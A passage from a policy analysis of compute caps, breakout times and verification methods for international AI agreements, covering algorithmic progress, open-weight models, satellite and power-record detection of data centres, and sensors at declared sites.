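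Other proposals allow much larger runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and caps of 10²⁷ from Miotti and colleagues and from Aguirre. The last two proposals would also require a licence for runs above 10²⁵. Under the table's assumptions, 100,000 H100e would take nearly ten months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and a million would take 29 days.

Some of these proposals also limit how much computing power anyone may have in one place or use at once. Combined with a FLOP cap, this limit sets a minimum time for a prohibited run. MIRI's draft requires any cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared, monitored site. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100e take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The next table applies the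 40 per cent figure to all four proposals.

| Proposal | FLOP cap | Chip or speed limit | Minimum time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 16 H100e outside monitored sites | 5 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none listed | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second (about 10,000 H100e) | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP a second (about 100,000 H100e) | 9.5 months |

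These minimum times hold only if the cheater stays within the chip limit. A state that secretly assembles 1,000 H100e needs 29 days to reach MIRI's cap instead of five years, but it must first break the chip limit, and monitors can look for the chips before training starts. A cheater could also spread a run over many small clusters, each under the limit. To address this, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends the rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

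A lower FLOP cap also takes less time to break. With 100,000 H100e, a state could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, whereas reaching 10²⁷ would take most of a year. But a model just above 10²⁴ is much weaker than one just above 10²⁷, so the longer time doesn't make the higher cap safer. Scher and colleagues chose a cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to allow for better algorithms, and they acknowledge that nobody knows where that level is. If it were 10²⁶, the same state would still need most of a month to reach it after breaking a 10²⁴ cap. Monitors therefore need to estimate both the breakout time, which is the time to break the cap, and the time to train a model large enough to be dangerous.

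### Reinforcement learning, data and failed runs

The table treats a run as one continuous process at a steady speed, but modern training has at least two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The chips spend much of this second phase generating attempts, and they run less efficiently when doing so than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text, and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

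Low utilisation during reinforcement learning can lengthen a run considerably. Suppose that half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 H100e is reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation. Pre-training then takes 15 days and reinforcement learning 58, so the whole run takes 73 days rather than the 29 it would take if both phases ran at the pre-training utilisation. Dean guessed that reinforcement learning would account for half of a leading company's training compute in 2025 and 60 per cent in 2026.

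The state also has to prepare its training data, some of which may come from AI models. Dean guesses that OpenAI used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to generate such data in 2024, not much less than the 3 × 10²⁶ he assumes for its main pre-training run. A state could do much of this work before the run and, with spare chips, could also generate data during training.

Failed runs are harder to allow for. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, so they usually lose little progress when a chip breaks. But if they discover a mistake in the training method late, they can lose the whole run. If a covert project had to start over after 20 days, a 29-day run would take 49 days.

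### Experiments before the final run

Developers try to avoid such mistakes by testing their methods first. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas considers these tests essential before a company commits to a long pre-training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that pre-training also requires months of planning and reserved hardware.

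Experiments and other research can take far more compute than the final run. Denain and Wu compared the two for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending on research and development (R&D) compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated how many FLOP it took to train the two companies' released models, then converted this into dollars using the training-time formula and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate of about $500 million for final runs in 2024, out of $5 billion spent on R&D compute.

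Final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model whose training compute is very uncertain. Excluding that model from the final runs lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but this is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes the research that went into the model.

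Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Spending is arguably the better measure for breakout time, because a rented chip costs roughly the same per hour whatever it is used for, so the share of spending is close to the share of chip time. If a covert project did all its research on the same chips as its 29-day final run, the whole project would take about four months at MiniMax's ratio, eight at Z.ai's or ten at OpenAI's.

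Other estimates for OpenAI give training a much larger share. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a report in The Information that the company spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. Dean's best guess for that year is that 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute went on training runs, 20 per cent on generating data and 4 per cent on experiments. Part of the gap may be due to definitions, because Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models, while the other estimates may include large runs that never led to a release.

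Few direct measurements exist of the share of compute used by final training runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that for Moshi, a speech model from a small laboratory, final runs used between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of the compute, depending on the part of the model and the phase of training. This supports the view that most of the compute goes to other work, although a small laboratory trying out a new kind of model may experiment more than a state copying a familiar one.

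A cheater probably wouldn't need to repeat all this work after the agreement starts. It could do some of the research beforehand, and under a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ it could legally run many of its trials at smaller scale on declared chips. MIRI's draft makes this harder because it restricts research as well as training. A covert project would also want only one model, while companies develop several. But copying the leaders doesn't seem to remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from published research and competitors' models, yet still spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

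One month is a reasonable estimate for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100e if the state has finished its research and mostly needs to do pre-training. A state that still had to do the research could need most of a year.

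## How existing models and better algorithms shorten the breakout

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a dangerous ability, though not the compute needed to break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A state with 10,000 hidden chips therefore gets closer to a dangerous model every year, even if it obtains no more chips. It can save more time by starting from an existing model and by using existing models to help with the research.

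### Less compute for the same ability

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 H100e about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The time the same chips would need to train an equally capable model a year later depends on how fast training methods improve. Published estimates of this improvement range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a roughly threefold reduction each year (a factor of 2.7, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 6.3).

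Newer data give a higher figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They then estimated how much extra compute improves ability by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. This gave an estimate of about sixfold a year. However, they had only twelve suitable Meta models, from three generations. The two older generations imply four- or fivefold a year, but the newest implies twentyfold. The full range is 1- to 50-fold.

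MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once a model has reached it. For each level of ability, Aaron Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least compute. The median across levels was a sixteenfold fall each year, and a weighted average gave sixtyfold. At one level the fall was 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached it first with an enormous training run and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. That difference does not reflect a vastly better algorithm invented during the week. Scher's overall guess is a twentyfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

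Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Its author contributed to some of the other estimates and considers all of them shaky. The table shows how each rate would change the length of the 290-day run if the chips and the target ability stayed the same.

| Fall in FLOP needed | Basis | After one year | After two years |
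|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 97 days | 32 days |
| 6 times a year | Combined benchmarks, central estimate | 48 days | 8 days |
| 10 times a year | Epoch AI author's guess | 29 days | 3 days |
| 16 times a year | Catch-up progress, median | 18 days | 27 hours |
| 60 times a year | Catch-up progress, weighted average | 5 days | 2 hours |

The two-hour figure is too short to plan around, because preparing the data and testing the method would take far longer, and a rate measured over two unusual years may not last. But even if the rate were only threefold a year, a run that gave monitors more than nine months when the agreement began would give them about one month two years later.

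Which row applies depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period, or three to four times a year. For a modest score that companies had already reached in January 2023, the smallest sufficient run by a major developer shrank fiftyfold in about two years. But among the very best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. A violator seeking an ability that companies had reached before the agreement can therefore expect the faster, catch-up rates, while one seeking an ability nobody has yet reached will depend much more on chips.

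Breakout time also depends on the violator's skill. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in efficiency, a larger gap than most estimates of a year's progress. A secret team cut off from the rest of the field might train models inefficiently, but monitors couldn't count on that.

Small projects may also gain less from new methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gains it studied to two changes that help mainly in large training runs: the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. In one of the experiments, which Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern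 holds generally, a compute cap would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, because researchers couldn't test them at scale. But the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred million times smaller than the run in the table. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. If so, researchers confined to small runs might find methods that work there.

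All these rates come from years when companies could do research freely and add chips and staff quickly. An agreement that restricted research would presumably slow progress. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other states might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. But a restriction can only stop new discoveries, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

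### Starting from existing weights

A violator can start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. It can use a model that the agreement permits, stolen weights, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier version of this finding had put the lag at three months. The lag is longer in some areas, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, which developers can prepare for more easily. A reasonable overall range for the lag is four to eight months.

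These lags describe companies with many chips and large research staffs, so a covert project with 10,000 H100e would probably take longer to close the same gap. The lag does show the worst starting point a violator could have, because nobody can recall an open model, even if an agreement locked up the closed ones.

Epoch AI's data show how much compute a latecomer can save. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released with open weights that December, scored 146 on about 4 × 10²⁴. With 10,000 H100e, a state would need four years to repeat the first run and 12 days to repeat the second, though it could skip the second run by downloading the weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative and critics of the MIRI estimate regard xAI's models as inefficient for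 their size. Some of the saving may also come from distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute.

A violator who starts from an existing model must still do the further training that would make it dangerous. MIRI's draft agreement limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 H100e would pass in seven hours, or in just over a day at the low utilisation typical of reinforcement learning. It is unknown how much further training a dangerous ability would take. In the earlier example of a 73-day run on 100,000 H100e, pre-training took only 15 days, so a violator who still needed all of the reinforcement learning would save only 15 days. An existing model probably saves more in research. At the three companies that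 Denain and Wu studied, final training runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending. Whoever holds the finished weights benefits from the rest of that spending, but would still need to know how to improve the model.

Stealing a model's weights would eliminate the lag. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Closed models are unlikely to be so much larger that their size alone would prevent theft.

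### AI systems that do AI research

Better algorithms have so far come mainly from human researchers, and AI systems are taking over part of that work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that this could shorten breakout times quickly, because the work is mostly intellectual, so AI systems may be able to do it relatively early, and because developers can use a better training method in their next run.

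In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. IFP, an American think tank, then reviewed the companies' own figures on this automation. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent. Anthropic also reports that its models now clearly outperform people on a timed task of speeding up model training, and that over eight months they became much better at open-ended problems from its technical staff. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks are automated by 2032.

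It is less clear whether this has made AI progress faster. In Anthropic's own benchmarking, its Mythos models began a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The independent measure deserves more weight, though it covers many companies and could miss a recent change at one of them. Using the same kind of data, Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain in ability nearly doubled around April 2024. That was probably too early for automated research to be the cause, and they link the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only keep the present trend going.

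At the threefold annual rate of progress, the 290-day run would fall to 97 days after a year. If AI assistance doubled the pace, so that two years of progress took one, it would fall to 32 days instead.

Barnett mainly worries that such progress could continue despite a limit on training. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If it could do AI research by itself, it might keep finding better algorithms on hardware too small for anyone to monitor. But testing ideas also takes chips, so a covert project would have to divide its hardware between running the AI researchers, trying out their ideas and training the final model. Epoch AI's essay argues that this shortage of compute would probably prevent runaway progress. It still gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating AI research, which would make a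 breakout calculation almost useless.

### A limit defined by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would build this moving target into the agreement itself. The most capable permitted model would have to be weak enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need a set amount of time to reach a dangerous one. The proposal's author is dissatisfied with the usual limits, such as freezing AI at its current level, banning models above a danger threshold, or capping chips and FLOP, because a model can be harmless in itself and still bring a violator within a few months of a dangerous one.

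He counts a model as dangerous if it could improve its successors without human help or enable biological attacks on people. He wants the team to need at least two to three years to build one. The Iran deal aimed for one year, and he thinks slow-moving governments need at least about that long to react. But AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment, so he adds a margin. He would rather aim for three years and turn out to have one than aim for one and turn out to have four months.

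The author believes the leading companies are only one to two years from self-improving AI at current rates, so a target breakout time of two to three years would require governments to roll AI back from the current frontier. His instinct is to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable 5.1. Governments could roll back less if they allowed fewer chips, since a team with less hardware takes longer to reach self-improving AI from the same starting point. In his illustration, permitting GPT-6 with a given maximum number of chips might leave the same breakout time as permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

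The limit would also keep changing. The author expects a ban on research into more efficient algorithms to stop most but not all such work. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the authority in charge might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to the previous one. If someone published the weights of a model above the limit, destroying other copies would achieve little, so the authority would cut the number of chips anyone may hold.

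The reasoning is sound, but breakout time is hard to calculate this way. The estimate has to combine chips, algorithms and existing weights, as the Iran negotiators combined centrifuges and uranium, and it has to assume that a violator starts from the best model available.

### Can anyone measure the distance?

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because they knew how much uranium a bomb needs and how fast the centrifuges could enrich it. Tests can show roughly what permitted AI models do now, but nobody has yet trained a model that everyone agrees crosses the breakout threshold, so nobody knows how much more compute or research it would take to get there. Barnett concludes that it may be impossible to tell when AI has passed the point where governments can still restrain it, so he recommends acting early.

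The proposal's margin for error also looks too small. It allows for estimates that are wrong by a factor of three, as when three years turn out to be one, or one year turns out to be four months. Epoch AI's interval for software progress alone is 2 to 50 times a year. After one year, the 290-day run could take anywhere from 6 to 145 days, a factor of 25. Restricting research should narrow that range, but we can only guess by how much. The proposal's estimate of one to two years also describes companies with enormous numbers of chips. A hidden project would have far fewer, so the true breakout time might already be longer than that, but the proposal doesn't calculate it.

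Monitors could watch for signs that public AI progress was speeding up. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data and found that their method could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the trials where none had occurred. An authority that might respond by destroying models worth billions of dollars would need a false-alarm rate much closer to the IAEA's usual limit of 5 per cent. The method also could not measure a covert project's progress directly, because the project would publish no scores.

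It is easier to tell whether a change lengthens or shortens the breakout time than to estimate the breakout time itself. Fewer chips or weaker permitted models lengthen it, and leaked algorithms shorten it. A government can therefore use the proposal to choose between options, even if it can't honestly claim that any of them provides two years of breakout time.

### A moving limit or a fixed FLOP cap

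States would have strong reasons to resist a limit that moves. A company could lose a product it had built legally because someone else published a paper. The losses would be uneven because the models the author would destroy first are American, while many of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies and would survive. Neither side could prove that it had deleted every copy, so a government that destroyed its best model would have to trust that its rival had done the same.

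A fixed FLOP cap avoids much of this. Everyone knows in advance what it forbids, and inspectors can check compliance from the number of chips and their running time, without deciding how dangerous a model is. But as algorithms improve, the same cap permits more capable models every year. To keep blocking the same ability, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, and to 10²² if it improved tenfold. Small clusters would then start to matter, because the 16 H100e that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²².

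Better algorithms may already be making it possible to match recent models with less compute than MIRI's proposed cap. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly four times the cap. Scher predicted in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that a year later someone would match it with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A reader who thought his method unreliable still predicted 3 × 10²³, which is also well under the cap.

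As a compromise, an AI agreement could follow the Iran deal, which stated its limits as caps and left the one-year breakout target out of the text. It could state its limits in FLOP and chips, use a breakout target to set them, and lower them on a schedule the parties accept when they sign. A schedule based on threefold progress would probably be too slow, and one based on sixtyfold would soon prohibit almost everything. But governments could plan around a schedule set in advance, and they wouldn't have to agree on how close the world was to a dangerous model each time the caps came down.

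## What monitors can see, by size and type of site

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100e takes more than nine months, but monitors can use that time only if they find out that the site exists. By the standard in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a good monitoring method gives warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage and misses few violations. How reliably monitors detect violations depends mostly on the size of the site and whether the state has declared it.

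Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under monitoring. They divide the task into three problems:

- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means following every new chip from the factory into a monitored site;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared;
- preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that nobody misuses the chips in monitored sites.

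For chip tracking, monitoring of declared sites and the search for hidden chips, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation can get before the available methods stop working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a hidden site looks more like an ordinary building as it shrinks. The other two tasks don't become much harder when a smaller cluster is enough for a violation, since chip tracking relies on a handful of factories whatever the cap, and monitors at declared sites check each chip individually. Both tasks do cost more, because more people could then commit a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight published proposals and found that they concentrate on controlling declared chips and pay less attention to tracking chips and finding hidden ones.

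If chip tracking worked perfectly, monitors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Satellite and aerial images

Satellites are the one physical search method that needs no cooperation from the state under suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that at a large site an analyst can pick out big halls with flat, pale roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with fans large enough to count. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. But Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings.

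Cooling is the most useful clue, and it varies with the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat, enough to justify cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW and usually serve buildings much larger than a 2,000-square-metre data centre. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside such a small data centre would therefore look unusual.

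A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units, the kind that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

Infrared images can add evidence that a building is in use, since chips that run constantly keep it within a narrow range of temperatures all day. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal imagery, published a 3.5-metre resolution image of a working data centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). It shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. But the site belongs to a bitcoin miner, and monitors could not tell from heat alone which kind of chip was producing it.

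Ordinary images are better for following construction than for checking what a finished site is doing. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Monitors could check a government's declarations in the same way. Finding an undeclared project would have been harder, because in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the data centre, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some storage units.

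Aircraft and drones provide finer detail and can photograph a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace. In Memphis, an aerial survey in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, where the company had been offered permits for 15. A state with a covert site could refuse such a flight.

### The evidence for a 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW, based on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. They report that the classifier found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

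Four misses are too few to establish the classifier's detection limit. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to work anywhere between 3.2 MW and the size of the smallest site it found. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of sites above 10 MW. If there were 20, finding all of them would still be statistically compatible with a true detection rate of about 86 per cent.

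They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads, roughly as many as the highest estimate they cite for the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single open study. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists with years of experience in satellite imagery is more pessimistic. The analyst doubts that anyone could find even sites of 50 to 100 MW without already knowing where they were, because the buildings may be too generic. The analyst also considers automated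 detection mostly conceptual for now, although attempts go back at least to *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016). The two positions are closer than they look, because a classifier can do well on a labelled sample and still be a poor tool for searching a country.

Any such limit is also a limit on power in megawatts, because satellite images show the cooling equipment, not the chips. As chips become more efficient, more computing capacity will fit below the limit. The gain is still small at the largest sites. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, at 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW of computing equipment, or about 12,000 H100e per 10 MW, compared with about 10,000 with H100s.

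### Power records and ground sensors

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity at some times of day than at others, while a data centre's consumption is high and nearly flat. A constant load of 10 MW therefore stands out in a utility company's records. It does not identify the site as an AI data centre, because cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also have high, nearly flat consumption.

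Smaller loads are even harder to interpret. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 1 MW, the power that 1,000 H100e need. A site with 100 H100e would draw about 0.1 MW, and its electricity bill would resemble those of millions of businesses in the United States alone.

Monitors also need the utility to hand over its records, which a government that was breaking an agreement would probably not allow. The records are most useful when combined with satellite images. Records can show that some buildings that look ordinary from above use a suspicious amount of power, and images can show that some heavy users are obviously smelters or paper mills. Using both methods therefore leaves fewer sites to investigate than using either alone.

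Other sensors can help once monitors suspect a site. Cooling compressors and fans cause vibration and noise, and computers emit electromagnetic signals. Instruments near the site can detect all of these, even from underground, where satellites can't see. They are no use for searching a whole country because monitors have to place them close to the right building. Intercepting communications also has limited promise, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site, and the data that enters and leaves is modest and intermittent. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate a minimum detectable size for either method, and they expect deliberate concealment to weaken both.

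### Production and sales records

Making, shipping and buying chips creates records long before the chips use any power. Public records already link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in the earlier ownership counts, or 78 per cent, to a company. These figures are evidently in H100e rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

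Monitors with access to sellers' records could identify many of the remaining owners. This would require cooperation from chip makers, dealers and cloud companies. Most of these are outside any one suspect state, so no such state could block the whole inquiry by itself.

Knowing who owns a data centre doesn't establish who is using its chips, because companies rent chips to one another and these arrangements are sometimes secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which requires sellers to check who their customers are.

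Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres gives some idea of how many chips outsiders can locate. It began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, these sites held about 2.5 million H100e, around 15 per cent of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide by then. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same 15 per cent to their later total of 20.2 million, which slightly overstates the catalogue's original count. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the catalogue's coverage at 44 per cent of global AI compute across 86 sites, and a more recent version lists 96.

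Independent researchers nearly tripled their coverage in ten months, which is encouraging for monitors, but they were looking for sites that owners mostly weren't hiding. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, databases, social media and satellite images, then work out the details from images, permits and company documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure for any of these sources to mention, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. A covert site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would draw 10 to 100 MW, the range where the public catalogue is weakest.

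Estimates of what a known site contains are rough too. Epoch AI's researchers often infer a site's power use from its cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity can be twice or half their model's estimate. Monitors observing from outside might not catch a government that under-reported the chips at a declared site by a third.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work at a site can reveal things that satellites can't show, such as what the chips are for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways to verify an agreement, including three sources of this kind: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The analysis draws on 18 expert interviews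 and a literature review, and covers operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

They consider the human methods the closest to ready, because these have precedents and need no new technology. How well they work is much less clear. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and it must protect employees from their own government. Interviews require the government to make staff available, and are less useful if those staff can lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can act without permission, but other countries may find it hard to check their evidence, which could matter when governments have to agree on a response.

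All three sources can also produce false leads. An employee may misunderstand a project or hold a grudge, and honest people sometimes contradict one another. Someone who reports a secret data centre may have seen a military computer system that the agreement allows. A tip is therefore most valuable when monitors can use it to decide where to point a satellite or send an inspector.

Small sites are also harder to find this way. Koopmanschap and Barten note that they employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they leave fewer traces. But even a small covert programme needs people to obtain the hardware and researchers to design the model and run the experiments. A project with 1,000 H100e might be almost invisible from above and still involve enough people for one of them to reveal it.

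### Undeclared sites at four sizes

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions for four sizes of site. The third column shows the largest run each size of site could complete in 29 days, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Size of site | Power with H100s | Largest run in 29 days | How easily monitors could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | Detectable if nobody hides it, and difficult to hide, but monitors can't rule out a hidden one |
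| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it, but monitors can't rule out a hidden one |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | Much harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 10²³ FLOP | No distinctive sign from outside |

The first two rows depend heavily on whether the state tries to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to hide 100,000 H100e, but they don't estimate how likely monitors would be to find such a site, and they describe active concealment as under-investigated. The only ceiling they offer is the rough figure of a million unexplained chips from the ownership records. "Cannot be ruled out" could mean anything from a one per cent chance to an even one, and a government deciding whether to sign an agreement would want a narrower estimate. Intelligence agencies may know more about this than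 has been published.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the cap, and lower caps require much better detection. A state could break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month at a site that looks from outside like a hotel or a small hospital. To break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have to keep a site of 100,000 H100e hidden for most of a year.

Some prohibited work needs even fewer chips than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a finished model takes relatively little hardware, so monitors could be confident about how people use AI models only if they watched nearly every relevant cluster.

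Monitors must also consider the total computing capacity across several sites. If they found one site with 1,000 H100e, they would not know whether it was an isolated violation or one of a hundred. Purchase records and human sources are better than satellites for finding this out, because they may lead back to whoever is organising the programme.

### Misuse of declared sites

At a declared site, monitors know where the chips are and can attach instruments to them. They still have to distinguish prohibited training from permitted work on the same chips, such as inference (using a finished model to answer users' questions).

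Monitors can enter a site only if the state lets them in. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires states to accept continuous on-site verification of all the chips in their declared clusters. Monitors could use sensors, cut the power where doubts remained, and have samples of the declared work run again to check that the results match.

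Laboratory tests suggest that sensors could detect unauthorised training within seconds. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything different. In recordings from a separate day, the system flagged all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted between about five seconds and four minutes.

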